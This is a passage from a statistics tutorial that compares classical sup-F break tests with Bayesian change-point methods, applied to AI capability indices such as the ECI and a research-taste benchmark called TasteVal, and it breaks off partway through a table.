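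The date breaks this assumption because a short stretch of data gives a very imprecise estimate of a trend's slope. If the points are equally spaced, the variance of a fitted slope shrinks with the cube of the number of points, so a slope from half the series has about eight times the variance of a slope from the whole series. With a variable that does not trend, halving the data would only double the variance. The F-values at different dates are therefore not related in the way the table assumes, and their maximum has a different distribution.

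Hansen's solution was a fixed-regressor bootstrap. A bootstrap uses the data to generate many artificial series, and "regressor" is another word for an explanatory variable. Estima's *Fixed Regressor Bootstrap*, a help page for econometrics software, describes the procedure:

1. Fit one line to the whole series, without a break, and keep the residuals.
2. Multiply each residual by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
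3. Treat the results as a new series with the original dates, and calculate its sup-F.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose sup-F is larger than the real one.

The artificial series contain no break, and the analyst searches them in the same way as the real series. The p-value therefore accounts for the trend, the trimming and the uneven spacing of releases without a special table. The analyst need not add the fitted line back to the residuals, because adding a straight line to a series does not change F.

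Each residual also stays at its own date, so if early scores were noisier than later ones, as they are on the ECI, the artificial series will have noisier early scores too. Drawing residuals at random from the whole series would lose this pattern. But one bad measurement affects every artificial series at the same date, and ten or fifteen points give too few residuals to estimate the noise well.

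The number of artificial series matters less than the quality of the data, but it should not be tiny. MacKinnon (2007) calculates in *Bootstrap Hypothesis Testing* that a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of 0.022 with 99 artificial series and 0.007 with 999. With 99, a borderline result could easily change from one run to the next.

MacKinnon also tested how often sup-F tests give false alarms, using simulated series of 50 to 400 points. The standard limits worked very well when the fit had two parameters, but gave more and more false alarms as the number of parameters rose to seven or more. The false alarm rate of a bootstrap that drew residuals at random stayed close to 5%. The explanatory variables had no trend, so the standard limits may perform worse on a capability index than these results suggest.

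Bootstrapping does not always help. When MacKinnon's model predicted each value of the series from the previous one, the fixed-regressor bootstrap did almost exactly as badly as the table. Lee (2011) found that this bootstrap can badly misstate the false-alarm rate if the noise is correlated over time and its behaviour changes.

### Several breaks and uncertain dates

A long series may have more than one break. The analyst could try every combination of break dates, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Before trimming, there are 156,849 ways to place three breaks in a series of 100 points.

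*Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) gives an efficient way to find the best combination. A series of 100 points contains only 5,050 possible unbroken segments, so a computer can calculate and store the RSS of each one. It then builds the solution for the full series from solutions for shorter stretches. For instance, the best way to place two breaks in the first 60 points must combine the best way to place one break in some shorter opening stretch with a final segment ending at point 60. This technique, called dynamic programming, finds the exact optimum, and the number of least-squares calculations grows only with the square of the series' length.

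In the twelve-quarter example, the best pair of breaks falls after quarters 4 and 8, with average gains of 2.5, 1.5 and 4. The second break lowers the RSS only from 14 to 12, for an F of 2 ÷ (12/9) = 1.5, so there is no reason to add it. Because adding a break never makes the fit worse, Bai and Perron also discuss more formal ways to choose the number of breaks.

Their method can handle a trend whose level and slope both change but, as Estima points out, not one whose slope changes while the line stays connected. The stored calculations are done separately for each segment, but in a connected line each segment has to start where the last one ended. To find slope changes without jumps, an analyst can apply the method to the quarterly gains, where each slope change becomes a shift in the mean.

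Testing whether a break happened is a separate problem from estimating when it happened. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews methods for both and applies them to US labour productivity. The date with the largest F is only an estimate of the break date, and noise can move it. Bai and Perron provide confidence intervals for break dates under several assumptions about the noise.

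For a mean shift in a long series with independent noise, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval that extends about this many observations on either side of the estimated date:

$$\frac{11\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise and δ is the size of the shift. In the example σ² is about 1.4 and δ is 2, so the interval extends about four quarters in each direction, from quarter 4 to the end of the series. The approximation is rough for so little data, but it shows how imprecisely the twelve quarters date the break. More data from long before or long after the break would barely narrow the interval. A shift twice as large would make it one-fourth as wide.

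These intervals are also difficult to calculate. Zeileis and Kleiber, in *Validating multiple structural change models*, repeated Bai and Perron's examples with different software. They confirmed most of the findings but could not reproduce some of the intervals, apparently because of numerical problems in the original program.

### TasteVal: a break in experimental research taste

Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) used a sup-F test to find out whether AI models had begun to improve faster at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Their benchmark, *TasteVal*, has eight machine-learning research tasks. The model under evaluation decides which experiments to run, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human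 attempt at each task serves as the baseline.

Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best human needed 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model needed 10, the model has a multiplier of 2 on that task. GPT-4's average multiplier was 0.03, while Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, reached 2.30, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores and ignores how quickly a model reached them.

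They evaluated 20 models and fitted trends to the 17 that were at the frontier when released. A single straight line fitted the logarithm of the compute multiplier poorly. Models at both ends of the period tended to lie above the line, and those in the middle tended to lie below it.

Jaffe and Sherburn then tried a break at every release date that left at least three models on each side. They fitted separate lines before and after each date, so both the level and the slope could change. In the formula for F, *q* is 2, *p* is 4 and *n* is 17. The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

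One can roughly reproduce this number from the share of variation each fit explained, which rose from 82% to 96%. The unexplained share therefore fell from 0.18 to 0.04, so F should be about (0.14/2) ÷ (0.04/13), or 23. Rounding accounts for the difference from 26.5.

The p-value comes from 3,000 artificial series, made by resampling the residuals from the single-line fit. The whole search was repeated on each series, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a sup-F statistic of 26.5 or more. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3.0 months after it (1.7 to 5.0).

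They ran the same search on two other combinations of measure and horizontal axis.

| Measure and horizontal axis | Sup-F | p-value | Estimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier against release date | 26.5 | below 0.001 | Doubling time fell from 14.0 to 3.0 months |
| Compute multiplier against ECI | 14.5 | 0.003 | ECI points per doubling fell from 15.7 to 4.6 |
| Performance multiplier against release date | 7.2 | 0.12 | One trend, doubling every 14.6 months |

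In the search against the ECI, the line became steeper, again at GPT-5.2, which has an ECI of 153.5. This helps explain the acceleration, because the line would have stayed straight if every ability had sped up equally.

The two sets of rates also show roughly how much of the acceleration was general. Before the break, ECI rose 15.7 points in about 14.0 months, or 13 points a year. Afterwards, it rose 4.6 points in about 3.0 months, or 18 points a year. Growth in general capability therefore sped up by a factor of about 1.4, while growth in the compute multiplier sped up by a factor of 4.7. The intervals are wide, but most of the change appears to be specific to what TasteVal measures.

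The performance multiplier shows the risk of relying on the standard limits. Its largest F was 7.2, which gives 14.4 when multiplied by *q*. This is well above Andrews's 5% limit of 11.72, so an analyst using only the table would have reported a break. But 12% of the artificial series produced a result at least as large, which gives a resampled p-value of 0.12. This p-value is much more credible than the table's limit because the data consist of 17 unevenly spaced models and contain a trend.

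The largest F fell on the same date as it did for the compute multiplier, so there may still have been a smaller break that 17 models were too few to establish. But the shared date is weak evidence because both measures come from the same runs.

The two measures can also diverge because progress within a run tends to slow down, so a slightly better final score can represent many hours of computing. Claude Opus 5.5 finished only 14% above the human baseline on the performance multiplier, but its compute multiplier was 2.30. The compute multiplier is more useful for estimating how much computing a laboratory could save, while the performance multiplier is more useful for judging the quality of the final result.

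The date of the break is much less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks, and the runs within each task, 1,000 times and searched for the break again each time. The break fell on 11 December 2025 in 48% of these draws, at the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and at other nearby releases in most of the rest. It is therefore better dated to around the end of 2025 or the first months of 2026 than to a single day. Treating the December date as certain would have narrowed the interval for the new doubling time from 1.7–5.0 months to 2.3–4.8 months.

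This second bootstrap also addresses a weakness of the first. Resampling the residuals one by one treats the models' errors as independent, but all the models attempted the same few tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn say the errors are highly correlated. When they redrew the tasks and runs under a range of alternative methods, at least 91% of the draws still showed a break in every case except when they left out the two newest models, which lowered the share to 82%. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months throughout.

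One of the alternatives required the two lines to meet at the break. This matters because Claude Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.12 and GPT-5.2, released a few weeks later, had 0.28. Separate lines can fit such a jump, which would raise F even if the slope had not changed. With connected lines, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, so the faster pace does not depend on allowing a jump.

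When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, its median date for superintelligence moved from 2030.5 to 2028.9. That calculation assumes that the new trend will continue and that it carries over from tasks on a single chip to research at the leading AI companies. The sup-F test provides no evidence for either assumption, because it only compares the trends before and after a past date.

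## Computing the probability that the mean has shifted

The sup-F test result for the twelve quarters fell just short of significance at the 5% level. To calculate the probability that growth sped up, a Bayesian analyst must first state assumptions about how common breaks are, when they could have happened and how large they tend to be.

### The model and its priors

Assume that each quarter's gain is an average plus independent, normally distributed noise. Without a break, the same average applies to every quarter. With a break after quarter *k*, the average is μ₁ up to that quarter and μ₂ from then on. The analyst needs a prior for each unknown:

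- whether a shift occurred, for example even odds
- when it occurred, for example an equal probability for each of the seven dates that leave at least three quarters on both sides
- how large it was, for example a bell curve centred on zero for the difference μ₂ − μ₁
- how noisy the gains are, usually a prior spread evenly over the logarithm of σ, the standard deviation of the noise

Chernoff and Zacks (1964), in *Estimating the Current Mean of a Normal Distribution*, took an early Bayesian approach to averages that change over time. Their work led to a simple test for a small upward shift. The analyst subtracts the old average from each quarter's gain, multiplies the second quarter's difference by 1, the third's by 2 and so on, and adds up the results. Later quarters get more weight because more of the possible break dates come before them. Smith (1975), in *A Bayesian approach to inference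 about a change-point*, calculated a posterior probability for every possible break date. He worked through the calculation for normal data, which is used here, and for binomial data, which would suit counts of tasks passed and failed.

### From likelihood to posterior

Suppose for a moment that the analyst knows the date, both averages and the noise. The probability density of the observed gains, called the likelihood, is then

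$$p(y\mid k,\mu_1,\mu_2,\sigma)=\frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\sum_{t\le k}(y_t-\mu_1)^2+\sum_{t>k}(y_t-\mu_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The likelihood is higher when the averages fit better.

In reality the averages and the noise are unknown. A classical analyst would insert the best-fitting values. A Bayesian instead takes the mean of the likelihood over all possible values, weighted by the prior:

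$$p(y\mid k)=\int p(y\mid k,\mu_1,\mu_2,\sigma)\,p(\mu_1,\mu_2,\sigma)\,d\mu_1\,d\mu_2\,d\sigma$$

This step penalises the extra flexibility of a break, because most pairs of averages fit badly and pull the result down.

The same calculation with a single average gives the probability of the data without a break. Dividing *p*(*y* | *k*) by it gives the Bayes factor for a break at that date, BFₖ. The date is unknown too, so the analyst averages again, giving each date its prior probability πₖ:

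$$\text{BF}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\text{BF}_k$$

The analyst then multiplies the prior odds by this number, as before. The same terms show when a break probably happened, if there was one:

$$P(k\mid \text{break},y)=\frac{\pi_k\,\text{BF}_k}{\text{BF}}$$

The integral takes some work, so analysts often approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score for fit minus complexity. For one extra average, the approximation is

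$$\text{BF}_k\approx\frac{(\text{RSS}_0/\text{RSS}_1)^{n/2}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The numerator measures how well the best-fitting break at date *k* fits the data relative to the best-fitting steady rate. The denominator penalizes the break for requiring an extra average. With *n* quarters of data, the error in an estimated average is proportional to 1/√*n*, so only about 1/√*n* of the plausible values fit the data well.

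### The twelve quarters again

A break after quarter 8 lowers the residual sum of squares from 24.67 to 14, a ratio of 1.76. Raising this to the sixth power gives 29.9, and dividing by √12 gives a Bayes factor of 8.6. The other dates give much smaller Bayes factors.

| Last quarter before the break | Bayes factor | Posterior probability of this date, if there was a break |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.45 | 3.4% |
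| 4 | 0.30 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.46 | 3.5% |
| 6 | 0.63 | 4.7% |
| 7 | 0.54 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 8.64 | 65.2% |
| 9 | 2.22 | 16.8% |

Someone who had good reason to expect a break after quarter 8, and at no other time, could use the Bayes factor of 8.6 directly. With even prior odds, that gives a posterior probability of 90%. Someone who did not know the date has to average the seven Bayes factors, which gives 1.9. The posterior probability is then about 65% with even prior odds and 32% with prior odds of 4 to 1 against a break.

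With even prior odds, the probability that growth shifted at all is 65%. If it did, the probability that the shift came after quarter 8 is, by coincidence, also 65%. The overall probability that growth shifted after quarter 8 is therefore 43%.

A forecaster can use these results without deciding whether a break occurred. The best estimate of the current pace is 2.7 points a quarter if growth was steady, or 3.8 if there was a break, averaging over its possible dates. Weighting these estimates by their posterior probabilities gives 3.4 points a quarter with even prior odds, or 3.0 with prior odds of 4 to 1 against a break.

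### How large a shift to expect

The BIC approximation includes an implicit prior on the size of the shift. For a break after quarter 8, this prior is roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 2.4 points a quarter, twice that of the noise.

The integral has an exact solution if the analyst states the prior relative to the noise. Let *m* be the standard deviation of the shift divided by that of the noise. Then

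$$\text{BF}_k=\frac{(1+h)^{(n-2)/2}}{\left(1+h\,\text{RSS}_1/\text{RSS}_0\right)^{(n-1)/2}},\qquad h=m^2\,\frac{k(n-k)}{n}$$

The table shows the results of applying this formula to the twelve quarters and averaging over the same seven dates. It gives *m* in points, converted using a noise of about 1.2 points.

| Typical size of shift in the prior | Bayes factor | Posterior from even odds |
|---|---|---|
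| 0.6 points a quarter | 1.2 | 54% |
| 1.2 points | 1.4 | 58% |
| 2.4 points | 1.2 | 55% |
| 6 points | 0.62 | 38% |
| 12 points | 0.32 | 24% |
| 120 points | 0.03 | 3% |

The BIC approximation slightly overstated the Bayes factor, giving 1.9 with nearly the same prior, when the exact value is 1.2. The approximation is meant for long series, and this one has only twelve quarters.

With the very wide prior in the bottom row, the data favour "no break", even though an analyst might choose such a prior to assume as little as possible. The prior puts nearly all its weight on shifts of tens or hundreds of points a quarter, and the observed shift of 2 points would be a strange outcome if shifts were usually that large. Once the prior is wide, doubling its width halves the Bayes factor, and a completely flat prior would drive it to zero whatever the data. Flat priors are therefore unsafe for the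 shift, though they are safe for the overall average and the noise, because both hypotheses contain those two parameters and any arbitrary constant cancels.

A reasonable width could be based on past changes in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's rates for reasoning and non-reasoning models, 14 and 6 points a year, differ by 2 points a quarter. Any width from 0.6 to 2.4 points gives a posterior between 54% and 58%, so the exact choice near 2 points hardly matters.

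These priors treat a slowdown as equally likely as a speed-up. If the analyst considered only speed-ups, the Bayes factor for a typical shift of 1.2 points would rise from 1.4 to about 2.5. Considering only speed-ups is legitimate if the analyst decided to do so before seeing which way the data went.

If the analyst fixes the noise variance at 1.4, which is the estimate from the best-fitting break, the Bayes factor rises from 1.4 to 2.3. But that estimate assumes the break is real. Treating the variance as unknown avoids this circularity, and a prior based on the published errors of the scores might be better still.

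### What it costs not to know the date

Equal probabilities for all dates suit an analyst who has no idea when a break would have come, but outside knowledge can justify unequal ones. For example, if the leading companies adopted a new training method at the end of quarter 8, the analyst might put half of the date prior on that split. The BIC approximation then gives a Bayes factor of 4.7 and, from even odds, a posterior probability of 82% that the mean shifted. As with a Chow test, this choice of date is not legitimate if the analyst singled out the method because growth rose afterwards.

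Trimming matters less here than it did for the sup-F test. The posterior probability of a shift is 68% with a minimum segment of four quarters, 65% with three, and 62% if a break can follow any quarter. An analyst can therefore include the most recent dates and compute a probability even for a break one quarter ago, though there will rarely be much evidence for a break that recent.

Many analysts skip the averaging and instead find the best date, compute BIC with and without the break, and keep the model with the better score. BIC's usual penalty is a factor of √*n* for each parameter. Counting only the extra mean as a parameter gives the Bayes factor of 8.6 above, which treats the date as known in advance. In 1988, Yao proposed counting the date as well, which raises the penalty to *n* and lowers the Bayes factor to 29.9/12, or 2.5. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024),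 a survey of methods for this model, reviews Yao's proof that the criterion finds the right number of breaks in the long run. The proof assumes that every segment keeps growing as data accumulate, but when new data arrive only at the end, only the last segment grows.

Zhang and Siegmund (2007), in *A modified Bayes information criterion*, showed that even Yao's penalty is too small, because a break date does not behave like an ordinary parameter. More data make an estimated average steadily more precise. They barely help with the date. Only a handful of the *n* possible dates therefore fit well, a share proportional to 1/*n* and not 1/√*n*. The proper penalty for the date is a factor of about *n*, and for the date and the extra average together about *n*√*n*. For one break, with a share *q* of the series before it, their correction gives

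$$\ln \text{BF}\approx \frac{n}{2}\ln\frac{\text{RSS}_0}{\text{RSS}_1}-\frac12\Big[3\ln n+\ln q+\ln(1-q)\Big]$$

(They derived the penalty for known noise. The first term here is the version for unknown noise.) With *q* at two-thirds, the Bayes factor for the twelve quarters is 1.5, close to the 1.6 from averaging over all eleven possible dates, so the correction has roughly the same effect as the averaging. The difference from ordinary BIC matters more in longer series. With 100 points and a break in the middle, even Yao's version overstates the evidence by a factor of five.

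The terms in *q* have the odd side effect of making the penalty smaller for breaks near the ends of the series and for several breaks close together. According to *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, the criterion performs less well when analysts also use it to choose the break dates, because it then tends to select short segments. Zhang and Siegmund mostly avoided this problem by generating the candidate dates with a separate algorithm.

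The software paper *fastcpd* (2024) derives a similar correction for models other than a shift in the mean. But *Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection* (2010) warns that approximations of this type are valid only for long segments, and the example has four quarters after its most likely break. For a series this short, averaging directly over the possible break dates is easy and safer.

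The correction also does not directly apply to a line that bends without a jump, because moving the bend by a quarter barely changes the fit. Epoch AI used BIC in that setting to choose between a straight trend in capabilities and a trend with one breakpoint.

### More than one shift

A series that covers many years may have shifted several times. Barry and Hartigan (1993) modelled this by letting a break occur at every position with the same probability *p*. Erdman and Emerson (2007) implemented their model in the software package *bcp*. The package draws many possible sets of breaks at random, favouring those that fit the data and the priors, and reports how often each date appears as a break.

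In this model, the prior for a segment's average becomes narrower as the segment gets longer. Its standard deviation is half as large for a four-quarter segment as for a one-quarter segment. Barry and Hartigan chose this so that the method could detect small shifts where there is enough data to estimate them.

Erdman and Emerson tried the package on 103 quarters of US real interest rates, from 1961 to 1986. It found clear shifts in 1972, 1979 and 1981, and a less certain one around the end of 1982. Bai and Perron's algorithm also reports a break at that last date, but without a probability. In simulations with one large shift, the Bayesian estimates of the averages were only slightly more accurate than Bai and Perron's. The advantage was greater when the series contained short segments or outliers.

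The package's defaults assume that breaks are common. They let *p* take any value from 0 to 0.2 with equal probability, which implies a 61% prior probability of at least one break in twelve quarters. Erdman and Emerson lowered the upper limit to 0.1 for the interest rates, but over 103 quarters that still implies about 90%. Anyone who runs such a package on a capability index should calculate this prior probability before interpreting the output.

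Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, describes the series with a hidden variable that records which regime each quarter belongs to. Each quarter, the variable can only stay in its current regime or move to the next one. This made it practical to fit more complicated models, such as those in which each regime has its own slope or noise as well as its own average. The analyst has to fix the number of regimes in advance, as *Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Multiple Change-point Model* (2015) points out. To choose that number, Chib fitted the model with different numbers of breaks and compared the versions by their Bayes factors.

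In both models, the prior probability of a break grows with the length of the series, which is more sensible than always starting from even odds. If each quarter has a 2% chance of starting a new regime, the prior probability of at least one break is 13% for the seven dates in the example and would be 55% for forty dates.

### How often AI progress breaks

The history of technology is one possible source of a prior. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to explosives, for large discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps equal to at least a century of progress at the old rate. It found a clear one in 32% of the trends, at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year. AI Impacts chose the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound. The two AI cases, the ratings of the best chess programs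 from 1984 to 2018 and the arrival of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, showed no jumps of even ten years.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a list on Wikipedia. The author judged that 12 of them had a big discontinuity and guessed that 4 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. The author gave AI a higher chance, perhaps 30%, of having such a discontinuity at some point, and put the rate at 2% a year if AI is that kind of technology. Multiplying the two gives 0.6% a year, or just under 2% over twelve quarters. A Bayes factor of 1.9 would raise this to about 3%.

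This is too pessimistic for slope changes, because a century of progress overnight is far more extreme than a doubling of the growth rate. AI Impacts also noted some lasting changes in the rate of progress, although it did not search for them systematically. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The prior for a slope change should therefore be higher than the prior for a giant jump, but these sources do not show how much higher.

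The record of AI progress suggests a much higher rate. METR's time horizons go back to 2019, and Epoch AI found one acceleration in them, in 2024. One break in about seven years implies a 35% chance of a break in any three-year period, which a Bayes factor of 1.9 would raise to 50%. But the rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event, and its 95% interval runs from one break every 15 months to one every 280 years. The analyst also cannot use this rate as the prior for testing METR's series, since that would count the 2024 acceleration twice.

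The probability also depends on the choice of comparison. A commenter on the Wikipedia-based estimate pointed out that a broad field such as robotics contains many technologies, so it is more likely to have a break somewhere than any one of them is. AI as a whole is also a broad field. A single index of AI capability may be steadier, but it might not be if it gives more weight to the skills that companies are working on hardest.

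### Reporting the result for several priors

The usual objection to this method is that the priors are arbitrary, which is partly fair. Reasonable people could choose a prior probability of a shift anywhere from a few percent to 50%, and twelve quarters of data will not make them agree. The analyst's best response is to publish the Bayes factor separately, so that readers can multiply it by their own prior odds, and to show how the posterior changes with the assumptions.

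| Prior on the size of the shift | Bayes factor | Posterior from 5% | From 20% | From 35% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIC approximation | 1.9 | 9% | 32% | 50% | 65% |
| About 1.2 points a quarter | 1.4 | 7% | 26% | 43% | 58% |
| About 1.2 points, speed-ups only | 2.5 | 11% | 38% | 57% | 71% |
| About 12 points | 0.3 | 2% | 7% | 15% | 24% |

Someone who starts with a 20% prior probability of a break ends up below 40% in every row. Reaching 95% with the Bayes factor of 1.9 would require a prior of 91%. The table contains no single correct answer, but it rules out a confident claim that growth has sped up. People who read it differently are mostly disagreeing about the prior probability of a break, which matters more than the prior on its size unless somebody seriously expects shifts of 12 points a quarter.

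Printing the prior next to the posterior also helps readers avoid mistaking an assumption for a finding. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of the time horizons, tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at some finite date. The posterior for that date was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained practically no information about it.

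Classical methods also depend on such choices. In their own analysis of the interest rates, Bai and Perron required at least 15 quarters in each segment and reported breaks in 1966, 1972 and 1980. Erdman and Emerson ran the same algorithm with a minimum of two quarters and found breaks in 1972, 1979, 1981 and 1982.

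## Why the two methods can disagree on the same data

The sup-F test and the Bayes factor are both based on how much better a trend with a break fits the data than a steady trend does. They differ in how they combine results across the candidate break dates and in the criterion for calling the improvement large.

### The shared likelihood ratio

For each candidate date *k*, an analyst can calculate how many times more probable the data are under the best-fitting break than under the best-fitting steady trend. This is the likelihood ratio. With normal noise and one extra parameter, it depends only on the F-statistic and the length of the series:

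$$\text{LR}_k=\left(\frac{\text{RSS}_0}{\text{RSS}_{1,k}}\right)^{n/2}=\left(1+\frac{F_k}{n-p}\right)^{n/2}\approx e^{F_k/2}$$

The approximation on the right works well for long series. If F is 10, it gives 148, but the exact ratio is 98 for 17 data points and three parameters.

The likelihood ratio rises with F, so both are largest at the same date. The sup-F test uses only the largest F and raises the limit to allow for the search over dates. When the date is known in advance, the 5% limit for F is 3.84, so the break has to make the data about 7 times more probable than no break does. When the test searches the middle 70% of a long series, the limit is 8.68, and the best break has to make the data 77 times more probable.

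A Bayesian analyst averages the likelihood ratios over all candidate dates and then reduces the result for each extra parameter. Suppose two series each have ten candidate dates and a sup-F of 8. In the first, F is 1 at the other nine dates, and the average of exp(F/2) is 6.9. In the second, F is 7 at four dates and 1 at the other five, and the average is 19.5. The sup-F test gives both series the same p-value, but the Bayes factor is almost three times as large for the second. A slope change without a jump usually looks like the second series, because moving the bend by a few weeks barely changes the fit.

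### A classical test that averages over dates

Classical analysts can average too. Andrews and Ploberger (1994), in *Optimal Tests when a Nuisance Parameter is Present Only Under the Alternative*, derived tests that do this. Zivot gives the formula for the best known of them, the exponential test, which for one parameter and *K* candidate dates is

$$\text{ExpF}=\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k e^{F_k/2}\right)$$

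The reasoning behind it is close to Bayesian. A test's power depends on the size and date of the break, so no single test is best against every possible break. An analyst can instead assign weights to the possible sizes and dates and look for the test with the highest average power. Gupta and Seo (2025) explain in *Optimal Break Tests for Large Linear Time Series Models* that averaging the likelihood over these weights merges all the possible breaks into one fully specified hypothesis. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two such hypotheses is their likelihood ratio, which here is a Bayes factor with the weights as its prior.

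If the weights for the size of the break follow a bell curve and the noise is known, the Bayes factor is

$$\text{BF}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{c}{1+c}\cdot\frac{F_k}{2}\right)$$

Here *c* is the prior variance of the shift divided by the squared standard error of its estimate. When *c* is large, the exponential is close to exp(F/2), so the Bayes factor is approximately the exponential test's average divided by √(1+*c*). When *c* is very small, the formula ranks series by their plain average of F. This gives a second test, AveF, which suits small breaks.

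The factor 1/√(1+*c*) explains much of the disagreement between the two methods. To get a p-value for the exponential test, an analyst compares the test statistic from the real series with those from simulated steady series. The factor multiplies all these statistics equally, so it doesn't affect the p-value. A Bayesian compares the Bayes factor with 1, so 1/√(1+*c*) has its full effect on the result.

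Andrews and Ploberger did not find the sup-F type of test to be optimal in average power. However, in *Admissibility of the Likelihood Ratio Test* (1995), they proved that any test with the same false-alarm rate and more power than the sup-F test against some breaks has less power against others. The sup-F test also identifies a likely break date, which the exponential test does not.

The exponential test uses the same *c* for every date, which amounts to expecting larger shifts near the ends of the series, where shifts are harder to detect. A forecaster would not choose quite this Bayes factor, because 2022 being near the start of the data is no reason to think that breaks in AI progress were larger then. Forchini (2008), in *Weighted Average Power Similar Tests for Structural Change*, notes that econometricians picked such weights to keep the formula simple. The choice may not matter much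 in practice, as Gupta and Seo cite earlier work in which most of the optimal tests behaved alike when they were designed for breaks of similar average size.

### Lindley's paradox

A test for a break can give a p-value below 0.05 even when a Bayesian comparison of the same data favours a steady trend. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox, after Dennis Lindley, who described it in 1957.

Suppose an analyst decides in advance to test for a shift at the midpoint of a series and gets a p-value of exactly 0.05. Under the analyst's prior, a typical shift is about twice the standard deviation of the noise. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the length of the series.

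| Data points | Estimated shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Bayes factor for a break | Posterior from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 6% |

With more data, a smaller shift is enough to reach a p-value of 0.05. A shift of 0.04 standard deviations is a little surprising if nothing changed, but much more surprising if shifts are typically fifty times that size. In the formula, *c* grows in proportion to the number of points while F stays at 3.84, so the Bayes factor keeps falling.

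Someone who expected tiny shifts would reach a different conclusion from the same 10,000 points. The p-value is also flawed, because a fixed threshold of 0.05 requires less evidence as the series grows.

The paradox is a minor concern for frontier series because they are short. With 17 points, BIC divides the likelihood ratio by only about 4 for each extra parameter.

### How much evidence a p-value can provide

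Even in a short series, a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. Berger and Delampady (1987), in *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, searched wide classes of priors for the ones least favourable to the null hypothesis and found that its posterior probability was still much larger than the p-value.

In 2001, Sellke, Bayarri and Berger, in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, turned this into a simple formula. If the trend was steady, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1. If there was a break, small p-values are more common. Sellke and colleagues described this with the density θ*p*^(θ−1), where θ lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller θ means that p-values crowd more closely towards zero. At *p* = 0.05 this density is highest when θ is about one-third, and there it equals 2.46. A larger break would usually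 have produced a p-value well below 0.05, and a smaller one would have spread the p-values more evenly. Choosing the best θ for each *p* gives the general bound

$$\text{BF}\le\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}$$

The table applies it to several p-values.

| p-value | Largest Bayes factor for a break | Highest posterior from even odds | Highest posterior from odds of 4 to 1 against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 62% | 29% |
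| 0.05 | 2.5 | 71% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 89% | 67% |
| 0.005 | 14 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.001 | 53 | 98% | 93% |

These are upper limits, and realistic priors often give less. Sellke and colleagues illustrate this with a long series of drug trials in which half the drugs have no effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to 0.05, at least 23% of the drugs are ineffective, and typically close to 50%.

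The Bayes factor of 10 in the earlier example does not contradict the limit of 2.5, because it applies when the analyst knows only that the test raised an alarm at the 5% level. Such an alarm means that the p-value was somewhere below 0.05, and many real breaks give p-values far below that. Once the analyst knows that the p-value was 0.049, the factor of 10 no longer applies.

The bound holds under several conditions:

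- The p-value is below 1/*e*, or about 0.37.
- The p-value is valid, which for a break at an unknown date means that it allows for the search.
- The null hypothesis is precise, such as "the slope did not change". The bound does not cover a null hypothesis such as "the slope stayed the same or fell".
- If there was a break, p-values concentrate near zero in a fairly regular way. Sellke and colleagues checked this for normal data but not for the sup-F test, so the bound is only a guide there.

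Someone who predicted the exact size of the shift could also exceed the bound. If the prior is symmetric between increases and decreases, a p-value of 0.05 can give a Bayes factor as high as 3.4. But Sellke and colleagues consider the class of all such priors too broad.

Although no trend is perfectly steady, Berger and Delampady showed that a null hypothesis of exactly zero change is a good substitute for one that allows a small range around zero, as long as the range extends less than about a quarter of a standard error in each direction. In the earlier example, the twelve quarters had a p-value of at least 0.065, so the Bayes factor could be at most 2.1.

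### The April 2024 break in the ECI

Epoch AI published the model scores along with its analysis of its own index, which makes the analysis a good case for comparing the methods. The data covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to these 17 points, and then a line with one bend and no jump. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, leaving out the first and last 10% of the release dates.

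The best date for the break was 8 April 2024. The slope increased by 85%, from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 points per year after it.

| Fit | Parameters | Residual sum of squares | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
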